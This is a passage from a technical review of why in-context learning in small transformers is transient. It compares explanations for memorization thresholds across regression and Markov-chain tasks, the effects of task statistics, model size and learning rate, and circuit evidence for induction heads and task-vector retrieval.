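Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. They point to a similar pattern in recent work on diffusion models, which generalize early and start to memorize at a later time that depends on the size of the dataset. When the dataset exceeds a size that depends on the model, the late memorization disappears. Such a limit would be compatible with all three explanations of transience, because none of them requires a network to adopt a memorizing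 solution it cannot represent.

### Why the measured times differ

The growth laws from these experiments seem to conflict, since one is slower than linear, one is faster than linear and one becomes infinite at a finite M. They describe different events in different tasks:

| | Raventós and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | regression | urns | Markov chains |
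| Measured from | start of training | start of training | appearance of bigram inference |
| Measured to | closest approach to ridge | halfway between the predictors | training loss below that of bigram inference |
| Growth with M | M^0.47, up to 2¹⁰ tasks | faster than M | (M₂ − M)⁻² |

A single network could follow both of the first two laws. Suppose that with 64 tasks it comes closest to ridge at step 10,000 and reaches the halfway point at step 20,000. With 1,024 tasks, the 0.47 law moves the closest approach to about step 37,000. If the halfway time grows as M^1.5, another invented exponent, the halfway point moves to step 1,280,000. The network would start to move away from ridge only slightly later but take far longer to finish the change. Midway through the change, an experimenter could reasonably describe the network as either generalizing or slowly memorizing.

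The exponents also depend on the learning rate schedule. Raventós and colleagues raised the learning rate linearly over the first 250,000 steps, so the cumulative learning rate grew as the square of the step number. If time were measured by the cumulative learning rate, the time of any closest approach within that period would scale as about M^0.94, which is nearly linear. In Carroll and colleagues' networks, the step with the lowest loss on new tasks grew with an average exponent of about 0.83 between 16 and 128 tasks. The published times therefore do not give a single exponent, even for similar events in the same task.

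### Why a network might stay near ridge

Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons why their networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression, but they reach no firm conclusion.

The network may lack the capacity to memorize the training tasks. To do so, it must approximate dMMSE well enough to beat ridge on those tasks, and no setting of the weights will achieve this if the list of tasks is long enough. In the experiments, this limit would have to lie near 256 tasks. A list of that length contains 2,048 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights, so storing the list is unlikely to be the obstacle. The network must also compare the context with every stored task, which may be harder. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some role.

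Alternatively, the runs may have been too short. In that case, the turning point should have moved later as the number of tasks grew, until it reached the end of the run. Carroll and colleagues note that it was still far from the end when transience stopped. A power law through the times for 16 and 128 tasks would put the turning point for 362 tasks near step 35,000 of 150,000. The turning points moved irregularly, so this figure is rough, but it resembles the break that Raventós and colleagues found in their longer runs. The runs could still have been too short, but only if the delay starts to grow much faster near the threshold.

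The network might also lose its ability to reorganize. The late fall in the estimated local learning coefficient began at about the time that networks with the longest task lists for which ridge was transient were moving away from it. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work by Hoogland and colleagues on a similar transformer, in which many weights collapsed toward zero during such a fall. If the same happened here, a network that had not started to memorize by then could be less able to do so later. Ridge would then last even though a better solution existed, and extra steps at the end of the run would do little to change that.

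Finally, the threshold could be a case where gradient descent departs from the Bayesian rule, though Carroll and colleagues have no alternative rule that predicts where this would happen.

### The effect of the learning rate

Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were finite and that their learning rate decayed. In the two-million-step runs, it peaked at step 250,000 and then fell linearly to zero. The second half of the run contributed only about 29% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last 200,000 steps contributed about 1%. A network that was about to move away from ridge regression late in the run would have had little opportunity to do so. Quadrupling the number of steps still quadrupled the summed learning rate, so the longer runs did test the effect of more training.

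Learning-rate decay can also hide the fact that a network has started to move away from ridge. Lowering the learning rate reduces random movement of the weights, which can bring the network's predictions closer to ridge near the end of the run, whatever the longer-term trend. This may have happened with lists between 2¹⁰ tasks and the threshold. Networks trained on these lists moved closer to ridge throughout the long run, but by the definition of the threshold, networks in this range end up farther from ridge when they train on more data.

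A constant learning rate causes the opposite problem and may explain why some of the networks Wurgaft and colleagues trained stopped partway to memorizing. They compare training to Gibbs sampling, a random search method that is more likely to settle into the best state if its randomness decreases slowly. Decaying the learning rate helped only in some settings, and even there the benefit could disappear with longer training.

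Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate at its maximum from step 50,000 onward, so a decaying learning rate cannot explain why their networks stayed near ridge, but random movement of the weights might. Memorizing a long list of training tasks lowers the loss only slightly, and noise from the batches could prevent the network from making the small adjustments needed to memorize them. Both sets of regression experiments found that ridge lasts above a threshold, but their learning-rate schedules could have delayed or prevented memorization in different ways.

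### Experiments that would decide the matter

The most informative experiment would start from a network that has already memorized. Researchers could take a list above the threshold, say 4,096 regression tasks for the small network, and train that network to copy dMMSE's outputs directly. If its loss on the training tasks never fell below ridge's, even after many attempts, ridge would likely last because the network's capacity is limited. If the copying succeeded, researchers could switch to ordinary training and see whether the network kept its lower loss. If it did, the network can hold a better solution than the one it normally finds, so ordinary training must be either too slow to reach that solution or stuck. A drift back to ridge would instead suggest that the threshold marks a real change in which solution training favours.

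Much longer ordinary runs could then distinguish slow training from stuck training. The main run would need a constant learning rate to preserve the network's ability to change. Copies split off at intervals would train briefly while their learning rate fell to zero, showing how much the network had memorized without the noise of a high learning rate. Each copy would need a control that had trained on new tasks throughout, and the list lengths would have to be closer together than powers of two. If the threshold rose each time the run became four times as long, memorizing would only be slow. If it stayed in place over several such increases, even though the network could hold a memorizing solution, lost plasticity or another obstacle in training would be the better explanation.

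For Markov chains, the proposed law can be tested below the supposed threshold of 7,000 chains. Ignoring the offset, it predicts that a network trained on 4,000 chains should take about four times as long as one trained on 1,000 to reach a lower loss than bigram inference, and that a network trained on 6,000 should take about 36 times as long as the one trained on 1,000. A network trained on 10,000 chains should never reach a lower loss than bigram inference. A single network that did would refute an upper threshold at 7,000, but one that did not would show only that memorization takes longer than the run.

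## Whether the number of tasks, their distribution or model size sets the threshold

Increasing M, the number of randomly drawn training tasks, gives the network more to store, covers the task space more evenly, and brings the tasks' statistics closer to those of the source distribution. These changes happen together, so experiments that vary only M cannot show which one makes a network generalize. Other experiments keep M fixed and change the tasks' statistics, or keep the same tasks and change the network.

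The three explanations lead to different expectations for these experiments. In the table, a lower threshold means that the network generalizes with fewer tasks.

| Change | Simplicity against accuracy | Race between circuits | Incomplete fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same M, statistics closer to the source distribution | little effect, unless the loss gap shrinks | lower, if memorizing slows down | lower |
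| Larger network | higher, if complexity costs it less | higher, if memorizing speeds up more than the general method | higher, if it learns complicated terms sooner |
| Stronger weight decay | lower | depends on which circuit shrinks more | lower |

Many entries are conditional because none of the explanations specifies how fast a particular network learns or how complex a particular predictor is for it to implement. Changing the statistics is the most useful test because the network and the length of the list stay the same.

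### Lists of equal length with different statistics

If generalizing is an early stage of memorizing, a network memorizes by using the third and higher cumulants of its task list. In a random list, these cumulants shrink as the list's length M grows, so the two normally change together. Turnbull and Simon separated them by building three kinds of list, each with 256 regression vectors in eight dimensions. Every list had a mean of exactly zero and identity covariance, and the mean and covariance are the only cumulants that ridge regression uses.

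| List | Size of third cumulant | Size of fourth cumulant |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 |
| Mirrored, fourth cumulant reduced | 0 | 2.39 |
| Mirrored, fourth cumulant removed | 0 | at most 0.002 |

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A mirrored list contains 128 vectors and their negatives, so its odd cumulants, including the third, are zero. An optimizer then moved the vectors until the fourth cumulant was either 30% of its starting value or almost zero.

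Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on these lists for 300,000 steps at a constant learning rate. All the networks initially approached ridge. Those trained on random lists were the first to begin memorizing, and those trained on lists with a reduced fourth cumulant began later. The networks whose list had no fourth cumulant kept generalizing until the end of training.

The random and mirrored lists differ in more than the fourth cumulant, since the random lists also have a nonzero third cumulant and the optimizer pushed the sixth cumulant of both mirrored lists toward zero. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two mirrored lists, where the network with the larger fourth cumulant also memorized sooner. The runs were fairly short, with 19 million sequences in total (64 per step), compared with 128 million in the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues. They show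 a long delay in memorization, but Turnbull and Simon expect the remaining cumulants to cause it eventually.

The trade-off view in its present form does not predict this delay. All three lists have 256 entries, and a program could store a mirrored list in half the space. The loss gap should also be similar, because dMMSE needs only about four examples to pick out one of 256 tasks, regardless of the tasks' fourth cumulant. With nearly the same gap and no extra complexity, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would predict the switch at about the same time for each list, or earlier for the mirrored ones. A network that has memorized a mirrored list might still have a higher local learning coefficient, in which case the version of the trade-off that Carroll and colleagues proposed would account for the delay.

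The result fits the race view if a memorizing circuit forms more slowly when there is little to learn from the list's low-order statistics. But that explanation comes from the analysis of cumulants, not from the race view.

### Closer to which distribution?

Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is "how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are". Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold for training vectors with Laplace-distributed entries, so the claim about how Gaussian the tasks are needs qualification.

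A Laplace distribution is far from normal, and so is a list of tasks drawn from it, however long the list is. With each entry scaled to unit variance, the distribution's fourth cumulant in eight dimensions has a size of about 8.5, which is larger than in the random lists of 256 normal tasks, which transformers memorized. Above the threshold, however, more training data still made the network better at new Laplace tasks. Raventós and colleagues compared this network with one that had received a new Laplace task in every sequence, and concluded that the first had learned the best predictor for the Laplace distribution.

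A predictor therefore becomes specific to the list only by learning how the list differs from its source. Cumulants that the list shares with the source also help on new tasks, so learning them is part of generalizing. When the source is normal, the list differs from it in every cumulant beyond the second, which is why the two descriptions agree in Turnbull and Simon's experiments.

### How few tasks can be enough

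The second half of the claim, that the number of tasks does not matter, has some striking support. Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on four tasks in three dimensions. They chose the tasks to have zero mean and the identity matrix as covariance. Up to rotation, only one arrangement of four vectors does this, the corners of a regular tetrahedron:

$$(1,1,1),\quad (1,-1,-1),\quad (-1,1,-1),\quad (-1,-1,1).$$

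The network's error on new tasks began to fall after about a million sequences and came close to zero. It was still low when training stopped at roughly 800 million sequences.

The long context helped. Each sequence had 96 examples, so the degree-3 estimate recovered 96% of the true task on average, compared with 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions. Memorizing the four tasks could therefore have reduced the training error only slightly. Random-feature networks are also slow to memorize, and Turnbull and Simon ran this experiment only once. The experiment shows that a network can learn a general method from very few tasks, but a transformer might abandon the method much sooner.

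Even with carefully chosen tasks, a short list can imitate its source only up to a point. Suppose a list of M tasks has the same moments as a normal distribution up to degree 2s. If M is smaller than the number of independent polynomials of degree s or less, some nonzero polynomial p of that degree is zero at every task on the list. The average of p² over the list is then zero. Its average over the normal distribution is positive, so the moments cannot match after all. The list therefore needs at least

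$$M\ge\binom{d+s}{s}$$

tasks. To match the mean and covariance takes d + 1 tasks, which is the four that Turnbull and Simon used in three dimensions. In eight dimensions it takes 9. Matching the fourth moments as well takes at least 45, and matching the sixth takes at least 165. A list of 256 tasks can thus have no fourth cumulant, but a list of 32 cannot, however carefully an experimenter places the vectors. The number of tasks still matters, because it limits how closely the list can resemble its source.

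Random lists need more tasks than these minimums, since their covariance is uneven. If the tasks have variance v in some direction, the degree-3 estimate recovers on average a fraction

$$\frac{Lv}{(L+1)v+\tau}$$

of the true task in that direction, where L is the number of examples and τ is the average variance of y. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the fraction is 0.63 when v = 1. For a random list of 64 tasks, a standard formula from random matrix theory puts the variances between about 0.42 and 1.83, so the fraction ranges from 0.44 to 0.74. In a direction that the list does not cover at all, v is zero and the network learns nothing.

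Turnbull and Simon observed the effect in random-feature networks trained on 1 to 1,024 tasks in eight dimensions. The error on new tasks matched dMMSE's up to about four tasks, then moved toward ridge's until about 64. The curve resembles the one Raventós and colleagues found in transformers, although random-feature networks cannot learn features. But Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once the network had nearly learned the degree-3 term, so the curve shows the error at that stage for each number of tasks. It does not locate a threshold above which generalization survives further training.

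### Solvable models that cannot memorize

A similar condition on M applies to linear attention. In *Asymptotic Theory of In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) calculated how a single layer of linear attention performs after training on M regression tasks. They considered the limit of large dimension d, with the context length and M growing in proportion to d and the number of training sequences growing in proportion to d². The model's behaviour changes sharply when M is about equal to d.

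The formula above suggests why. With fewer tasks than dimensions, the list doesn't cover some directions, and the layer learns to ignore them. Ignoring them lowers its error on the training tasks but makes it fail on new tasks that point in those directions. Once the list covers every direction, the layer can use the examples to estimate any task.

In eight dimensions this transition would come at about eight tasks, whereas transformers need hundreds or thousands of tasks to end training close to ridge regression. The two thresholds mark different events. The model can be used to derive how many tasks a network needs to learn a general method, but not when the network would stop using that method, because linear attention cannot represent dMMSE.

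### Covering more of the task space

All the lists so far came from a distribution that covers every direction. In *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead drew regression vectors from a cap on the surface of a sphere and varied the cap's width. Transformers trained on a narrow cap could handle new tasks only inside it. With a wide enough cap, they could handle tasks anywhere on the sphere, including regions that contained no training tasks. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough to generalize across the sphere if the tasks all lie close together.

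But the network does not seem to need training tasks near every possible new task. Raventós and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and 32, using a 12-layer network with vectors of 256 numbers. Each time they doubled the dimension, they also doubled the context length and raised the noise variance in proportion, which kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

| Dimensions | Approximate threshold | Numbers in a list of that length |
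|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2¹⁴ tasks | 131,000 |
| 16 | 2¹⁵ tasks | 524,000 |
| 32 | 2¹⁶ tasks | 2.1 million |

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, while the volume of the task space grows exponentially. If the network generalized by staying close to stored tasks, it would need vastly more of them in 32 dimensions than in 8.

The same results are evidence against a simple storage limit, in which the threshold is the point where the network runs out of room for the list. The threshold doubled when the length of each vector doubled, whereas a storage limit should have halved it. The list at the threshold contained 16 times as many numbers in 32 dimensions as in 8, so the network could apparently store much more than the list at the eight-dimensional threshold, unless it stored the longer vectors much less precisely.

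None of the three explanations predicts the linear growth. In the trade-off formula, higher dimensions make the table of tasks longer, which favours ridge, but they also make dMMSE more useful, because ridge needs more examples to determine w. Which effect is stronger depends on the fitted exponent β. For a kernel, the higher cumulants of a random list grow in total as the dimension rises, but the terms containing them take more data to learn. The context length also changed. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, a longer context slowed the in-context circuit and raised the threshold by itself, so this change may explain part of the increase in regression.

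### Wider and deeper networks

Raventós and colleagues found a lower threshold in their small network than in their main one. Making the small network either wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the main network wider, with proportionally more attention heads, had no visible effect. They suggest that capacity limits the small network but not the main one.

Model size raises the threshold up to some point, after which another factor sets it. The main network has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the smaller network (roughly 1.6 million against 0.2 million), and its threshold is also about eight times as high. The 12-layer network has about six times as many weights as the main network, but in eight dimensions its threshold was still near 2¹⁴. Its learning rate was lower, so the comparison isn't exact.

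Park and colleagues found that wider networks in the Markov chain task needed 1,024 chains instead of 64 to show bigram inference, the general method. They note that this disagrees with earlier work by Kirsch and colleagues, who found that wider networks learned general in-context methods sooner.

This sixteenfold rise concerns the lower threshold, which separates networks that form an induction head from those that don't. The regression threshold is more like the upper one, because it separates networks that move toward ridge with more data from those that move away. Capacity can matter at both thresholds. Early in training, a wide network might store chains so quickly that no induction head forms. Late in training, capacity may determine whether the network can store enough chains to outperform the general method.

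Reducing the number of states to two also seemed to favour retrieval, but this is weak evidence about long lists of stored chains, because retrieval and bigram inference make nearly the same predictions beyond a few hundred chains. In a sequence of 512 states, a typical two-state chain visits each state about 256 times, which determines each transition probability to within about 0.03. The context can then distinguish about ten levels of each of the two probabilities, or roughly a hundred chains. With 2,048 stored chains, about twenty would fit a typical context almost equally well, and their average is close to the answer from bigram inference.

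### Width in the trade-off formula

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLPs and found that wider networks memorized longer lists. They represent this effect with the complexity exponent β in their formula, which fell exponentially as width increased.

Small changes in β have large effects. In the earlier example of a thousand stored vectors, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.45 cuts the penalty from about 506 bits to about 271. If α is 0.5, the switching time grows with the square of the penalty, so the switch would happen in less than a third of the time. These values are illustrative.

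The formula fits the effect of width well but doesn't predict it, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β separately at each width and nothing in their assumptions requires β to fall as width increases. A wider MLP might instead just memorize faster, as Park and colleagues propose, and that difference could appear as a change in β when the formula is fitted to the outputs.

### A reduced model of the capacity limit

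Gibson and colleagues tried to find which part of a network limits memorizing. In their account of bigram retrieval, the network condenses the context into an internal summary that identifies the chain, called a task vector. (It is unrelated to the regression vector w.) A later MLP combines this summary with the current state to make a prediction. They built a reduced network that contains only these steps:

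$$\varphi_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\mathrm{Enc}(x_i,x_{i+1}),\qquad P(\cdot)=\mathrm{Dec}(x_t,\varphi_t).$$

The encoder is an MLP that turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and φ is the average of these vectors. The decoder is a second MLP. The reduced network has no attention layers, so it cannot form an induction head that could slow its memorization.

When trained on few chains, the reduced network had a lower loss than bigram inference on those chains but did worse on new ones. As the number of training chains, M, grew, the network lost its advantage on them. Gibson and colleagues treated the value of M at which this happened as the counterpart of the upper threshold, and searched for it in networks of different shapes.

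The limit grew roughly exponentially with the number of coordinates in the task vector, as long as there were fewer than 100. Exponential growth would be expected if the vector works as a label. For example, k coordinates with two distinguishable values each could label 2ᵏ chains. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the limit about tenfold, while adding a second hidden layer to the encoder changed almost nothing. Gibson and colleagues conclude that identifying a chain is fairly easy, and that the main difficulty is turning the label into the right transition probabilities.

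A vector of 100 coordinates can hold the frequency of every transition among ten states. With a vector of that size, the reduced network approached the loss of bigram inference on both training chains and new ones when the list of training chains was very long, but it still memorized when the list was short. Capacity alone therefore does not determine whether the network memorizes or generalizes, since the length of the list also matters.

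The limit in the reduced network was found by training, which doesn't establish what the decoder can represent. A decoder with one fewer layer might be able to store the chains but take too long to learn them. The experiment does show that a network can fail to memorize without competition from an induction head. If the task vector is also the bottleneck in full transformers, widening the main network, whose vectors have 64 numbers, should raise the upper threshold steeply.

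### Weight decay

Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude in their main network. The threshold fell with each increase, so the network generalized with fewer tasks, but its predictions above the threshold were also further from those of ridge regression. The researchers suggest that implicit regularization could explain why networks trained without weight decay move away from dMMSE at all.

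The trade-off view explains the lower threshold if weight decay increases the penalty on complicated solutions. Kernel regression also explains the loss of accuracy. In kernel regression, a stronger penalty raises ζ in the fraction learned of each component, λ/(λ + ζ), where λ is the component's eigenvalue. If ζ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, this fraction falls from 50% to 9% for a component with eigenvalue 0.01, but only from 99% to 91% for one with eigenvalue 1. The penalty removes most of the terms that memorize the list, but also a little of the term that generalizes. The analogy is loose, because weight decay in a transformer also affects the layers that form its features.

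If the memorizing and general methods are in a race, the effect of weight decay depends on which parts of the model it acts on. Nguyen and Reddy made the general method fade by applying stronger decay to the attention head than to the MLP. In the regression experiments, uniform weight decay had the opposite overall effect. It must therefore have hindered memorizing more than generalizing, but nothing in the race view predicts this.

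### Which explanation covers which factor

Incomplete fitting best explains how the statistics of the task list affect the threshold. It predicted that networks trained on the same number of tasks would memorize at different times, and it explains why a few well-placed tasks can be enough. It explains little about the effect of depth or width, because its calculations are for models with fixed features.

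The trade-off view can describe the effects of M, MLP width and weight decay with one formula, but its complexity penalty has to be refitted when the network changes, and a penalty based on the length of the list doesn't capture the effect of cumulants. The race view applies best to the lower threshold in the Markov chain task, where slowing one circuit moved the threshold without changing any solution. Faster memorizing would also explain Park and colleagues' results with wider networks, but the race view does not predict how dimension or the list's statistics affect the threshold.

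A limit on capacity is compatible with all three and fits the results for small networks and the reduced model. It does not explain why widening the main regression network had no effect, or why the threshold rose with dimension. No single factor therefore sets the threshold in every experiment. Capacity could be separated from statistics by training small and large networks on random lists and on lists without a fourth cumulant, with M just below each network's threshold. If the threshold depends on how hard the list is to learn, removing the cumulant should delay memorizing in both networks. The small network's threshold should barely change if it is set by capacity instead.

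## Whether the network contains two separate algorithms

A network whose predictions match a mix of two predictors may contain a separate mechanism for each, or a single mechanism that gradually changes from one predictor into the other. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted mix to their networks, and Wurgaft and colleagues used a posterior-weighted average. Both methods describe outputs, so they are compatible with either possibility.

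A network that runs two algorithms can give the same output as a network that runs one, as the one-dimensional regression example from the first section shows. After one example from the new task, a network that weighted ridge and dMMSE equally would estimate w as 0.62. A network that ran only dMMSE would give the same estimate if it used too high a noise variance, 0.55 instead of 0.25. After ten examples, the first network would estimate 0.70 and the second 1.00. More outputs can therefore rule out a particular single mechanism, but another one might still fit, so researchers need to examine a network's internals to find out which mechanisms it has.

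### Two circuits for Markov chains

Every block in a transformer adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input. Gibson and colleagues used this to draw their two-layer network as a graph with 23 connections, each carrying the output of one block to a later one. To measure a connection's importance, they ran the network on 512 sequences, replaced the vector on that connection with its average over the sequences, and recorded how much the predictions changed. Averaging removes any information the connection carries about a particular sequence. They kept the connections whose importance was above a cutoff, then cut all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked, and added or removed a few connections where this helped.

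Bigram inference uses an induction head, as expected. In the trained network, information about pairs of states also passes through the first MLP, although an induction head does not strictly need that MLP.

Bigram retrieval also begins by pairing each state with the one before it. The first MLP encodes these pairs, and the second attention layer averages the encodings over the whole context to form the task vector, without doing any matching. The second MLP then decodes this vector together with the current state, as in the reduced network from the previous section.

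The encoding must be nonlinear, because averaging a linear one would lose the information about transitions. For example, let A = 0 and B = 1 in the repeating sequences A A B B and A B A B. Any encoding of the form a × previous + b × current averages to (a + b)/2 for both sequences, since each state fills half the positions. The product of the two states averages to 1/4 for A A B B, where B follows B a quarter of the time, and to zero for A B A B. The first MLP can supply this kind of nonlinearity, but averaging by attention cannot.

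The attention patterns distinguish the two circuits without any cutting. If A_i is the attention paid to position i, then

$$n=\exp\Big(-\sum_i A_i\log A_i\Big)$$

gives the effective number of positions attended to, which is 1 for a single position and 256 for uniform attention over 256 positions. (Gibson and colleagues average the sum over sequences before taking the exponential.) In the second layer, this number is small during bigram inference and large during bigram retrieval. In the first layer, it is small in both cases.

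The unigram methods need even fewer parts of the network. For unigram inference, the first attention layer averages the states and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction. Unigram retrieval combines the same average with the current state and uses both MLPs. Neither circuit attends specifically to the previous state, which explains why slowing the part of the network that does so delayed the induction head but not early memorization.

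The clearest evidence for two circuits comes from two different networks, which leaves an important gap. Gibson and colleagues traced the generalizing circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the memorizing circuits in one trained on 32, which is too few for an induction head to form in their experiments. When they applied the retrieval circuit to networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, it performed poorly, and they needed many more connections to restore its performance. The network trained on 128 chains is the kind that generalizes first and memorizes later.

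### Swapping task vectors

Cutting connections shows which paths matter but not what information they carry. To test whether the task vector identifies the chain, Gibson and colleagues ran a network on a sequence from chain A and saved the output of the second attention layer at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from chain B, replacing that layer's output with the saved vectors. The network predicted the next state by applying chain A's transition matrix to the current state in the chain B sequence.

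The transplant experiment distinguishes retrieval from an induction head. The second layer of an induction head summarizes what followed the current state, so transplanting that summary would carry over a nearly finished prediction for the current state in sequence A. In the experiment, the transplanted vector supplied only the chain, and the current state came through another path.

The swap also worked in networks with 64 and 128 chains, where the simple traced circuit had failed. These networks must have extra connections, but they still use a vector that identifies the chain. A similar swap worked for unigram retrieval, using the output of the first attention layer as the task vector.

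During training, task vectors from the same chain formed increasingly distinct clusters, and the estimated information they carried about the chain's identity rose toward the maximum of log₂ M bits, or seven bits for 128 chains. A task vector might identify a chain only indirectly, by recording how often each transition occurred. To test this, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or the transition frequencies, and compared the results with those for vectors built specifically to encode one or the other. The network's vectors never held more information about the frequencies than vectors built only to identify chains. When the list of chains was short enough for the network's width, they held more information about identity than vectors built to record frequencies. This supports retrieval in the strict sense, where the network identifies the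 stored chain and then looks up its probabilities.

### Stored matrices in the neurons

If a network retrieves stored chains, its weights should contain their transition probabilities. Park and colleagues looked for them in the last MLP, where each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active. They passed each vector through the network's output layer, as if that neuron alone were making the prediction, to get one probability distribution per neuron. For each row of a transition matrix, they then picked the neuron whose distribution was closest to that row.

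The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true rows and the closest neurons at the end of training. Lower values mean better reconstructions. For comparison, an untrained network scored 0.34.

| Number of training chains | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Park and colleagues conclude that they can recover training matrices when a network uses retrieval but not when it uses bigram inference. The results for 4 and 2,048 chains fit this conclusion well. With four chains, the gap between training rows and new rows also widened as the network entered the bigram retrieval phase, but this network never went through bigram inference. The network with 64 chains did, and its gap is only 0.02.

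The small gap may reflect a limit of the method. The layer has 256 neurons, so each of the 40 rows in four chains could have its own neuron, but 64 chains have 640 rows. A network that stores all of those rows must spread them over combinations of neurons, which a search for the single closest neuron would mostly miss. Park and colleagues found that reproducing a training row took more neurons as the number of chains grew. They call the analysis preliminary and say that causal experiments could help confirm it. The task-vector swaps later tested retrieval causally, but not what individual neurons store.

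### Separate circuits with shared parts

Park and colleagues' attention maps for a run with 64 chains and one attention head per layer give the best view of the change within one network. The second layer attended to the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state during bigram inference, but almost uniformly during bigram retrieval. During retrieval, the first layer still attended to the previous state, and now partly to the current one.

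During the transition, the maps resembled a blend of the two patterns. Park and colleagues averaged the maps from the two phases by hand, and the result correlated strongly with the network's actual maps from this period. They take this as evidence that the network was running both algorithms. However, a single head has only one set of attention weights at each position, so it cannot match and average uniformly at the same time. The two circuits must have shared the head in this run, and the head changed continuously from one to the other, although the finished circuits are clearly different.

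Shared parts alter the race between circuits. The gate formula from the section on that view assumed that circuits a and b have separate weights. If they also share some weights θ_s, differentiating the same loss gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_s}=\frac{1}{\hat p}\Big(\vartheta\,\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial\theta_s}+(1-\vartheta)\,\frac{\partial p_b}{\partial\theta_s}\Big).$$

The leading circuit has the larger share ϑ, so it dominates the training of the shared weights. When both circuits require the same thing from those weights, training the leading circuit also helps the other develop. Both bigram methods require the first layer to attend to the previous state, so forming an induction head could build part of the retrieval circuit in advance. The methods conflict in the second layer, where one requires focused attention and the other diffuse attention.

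In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found both cooperation and competition between strategies in the classification task. After in-context learning faded, their networks used a hybrid strategy that relied on stored knowledge of the items but also needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the context. This strategy competed with in-context learning and eventually replaced it, but the two shared parts of their circuits. In-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid strategy was slowly developing at the same time.

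This result makes it harder to count the algorithms in the network. The two strategies can be told apart by their behaviour, because they make different predictions when the context contradicts the stored labels. But inside the network, neither is a self-contained unit that could have developed in the same way without the other.

A task-vector circuit can also generalize, so bigram inference in the outputs does not prove that an induction head produced it. The reduced network generalized this way when its task vector was large enough and the list of chains was long. Gibson and colleagues then forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to attend uniformly, which prevented it from forming an induction head. All four algorithmic regions appeared again once the network's vectors had about 100 coordinates. Such a network could in principle move between the two bigram predictors by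 changing only how it encodes and decodes the task vector. The main networks had vectors of 64 coordinates and did form induction heads, so this does not describe them.

### Whether regression networks compute ridge

No comparable circuit tracing supports the claim that regression networks contain a ridge mechanism and a dMMSE mechanism. The evidence comes mostly from the networks' outputs, and mostly on typical inputs. Carroll and colleagues warn that their analysis mainly concerns behaviour on sequences like those in training, and that their transformers may not closely approximate ridge or dMMSE on all inputs. They suggest examining the transformers' internal mechanisms to find out which solutions the transformers use.

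Ridge is a formula that applies to any set of examples, so unusual inputs can test whether a network computes it. If every output y is ten times as large, so is ridge's estimate of w. The dMMSE estimate cannot scale this way because it is always an average of stored vectors. In the table, the training list again holds w = +1 and w = −1, and the context has ten noiseless examples. The middle column gives estimates from dMMSE up to degree 3, the early stage of learning in Turnbull and Simon's account.

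| Examples | Ridge | dMMSE up to degree 3 | Full dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0.4 (true w = 0.4) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| x = 1, y = 4 (true w = 4) | 3.90 | 3.27 | 1.00 |
| x = 3, y = 1.2 (true w = 0.4) | 0.40 | 2.94 | 1.00 |

On ordinary inputs, ridge and truncated dMMSE are close. When the inputs are three times as large, ridge becomes slightly more accurate, but truncated dMMSE is off by a factor of seven because it multiplies Σxy by a constant that suits inputs of the usual size. Ridge instead divides by the actual size of the inputs in the context.

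Hill, Eyre and Creager ran similar tests in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025). "Out-of-distribution" has so far meant new tasks from the usual distribution, but here they changed the distribution that generates the prompts. Their transformers, trained on artificial linear regression, failed to generalize after these changes. Ordinary least squares applies the same formula to any prompt, so they concluded that the networks were not implementing it. They also found that prompts from the training distribution produced internal vectors that tended to share the same two leading directions, while prompts from other distributions did not. The strength of this pattern correlated closely with low loss.

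These failures are good evidence that transformers do not compute exact least squares, and they make exact ridge unlikely too. But the networks could still have a separate general mechanism. Transformers usually rescale each vector before every block, so even a dedicated ridge circuit might work only on inputs similar in size to those in training. A method built from the simple terms of dMMSE would also be accurate only near the training distribution. "Ridge-like on typical inputs" is therefore a safer description of the early stage than "ridge", whichever explanation of transience is correct.

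### What the regression results exclude

The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained outperformed dMMSE with a blurred training list, even at the blur width that worked best on new tasks. This rules out one simple form of the single-mechanism idea, in which the network just stores a blurred version of the list.

The result does not count against Turnbull and Simon's account, because the two describe versions of dMMSE that are imperfect in different ways. Blurring a list adds independent normal noise to its vectors. The cumulants of independent variables add up, so this noise raises the list's variance and leaves its third and higher cumulants unchanged. For example, a blur with variance 0.5 changes the first four cumulants of the two-task list from 0, 1, 0 and −2 to 0, 1.5, 0 and −2. Truncation keeps the variance and removes the higher cumulants, which tie dMMSE to the list.

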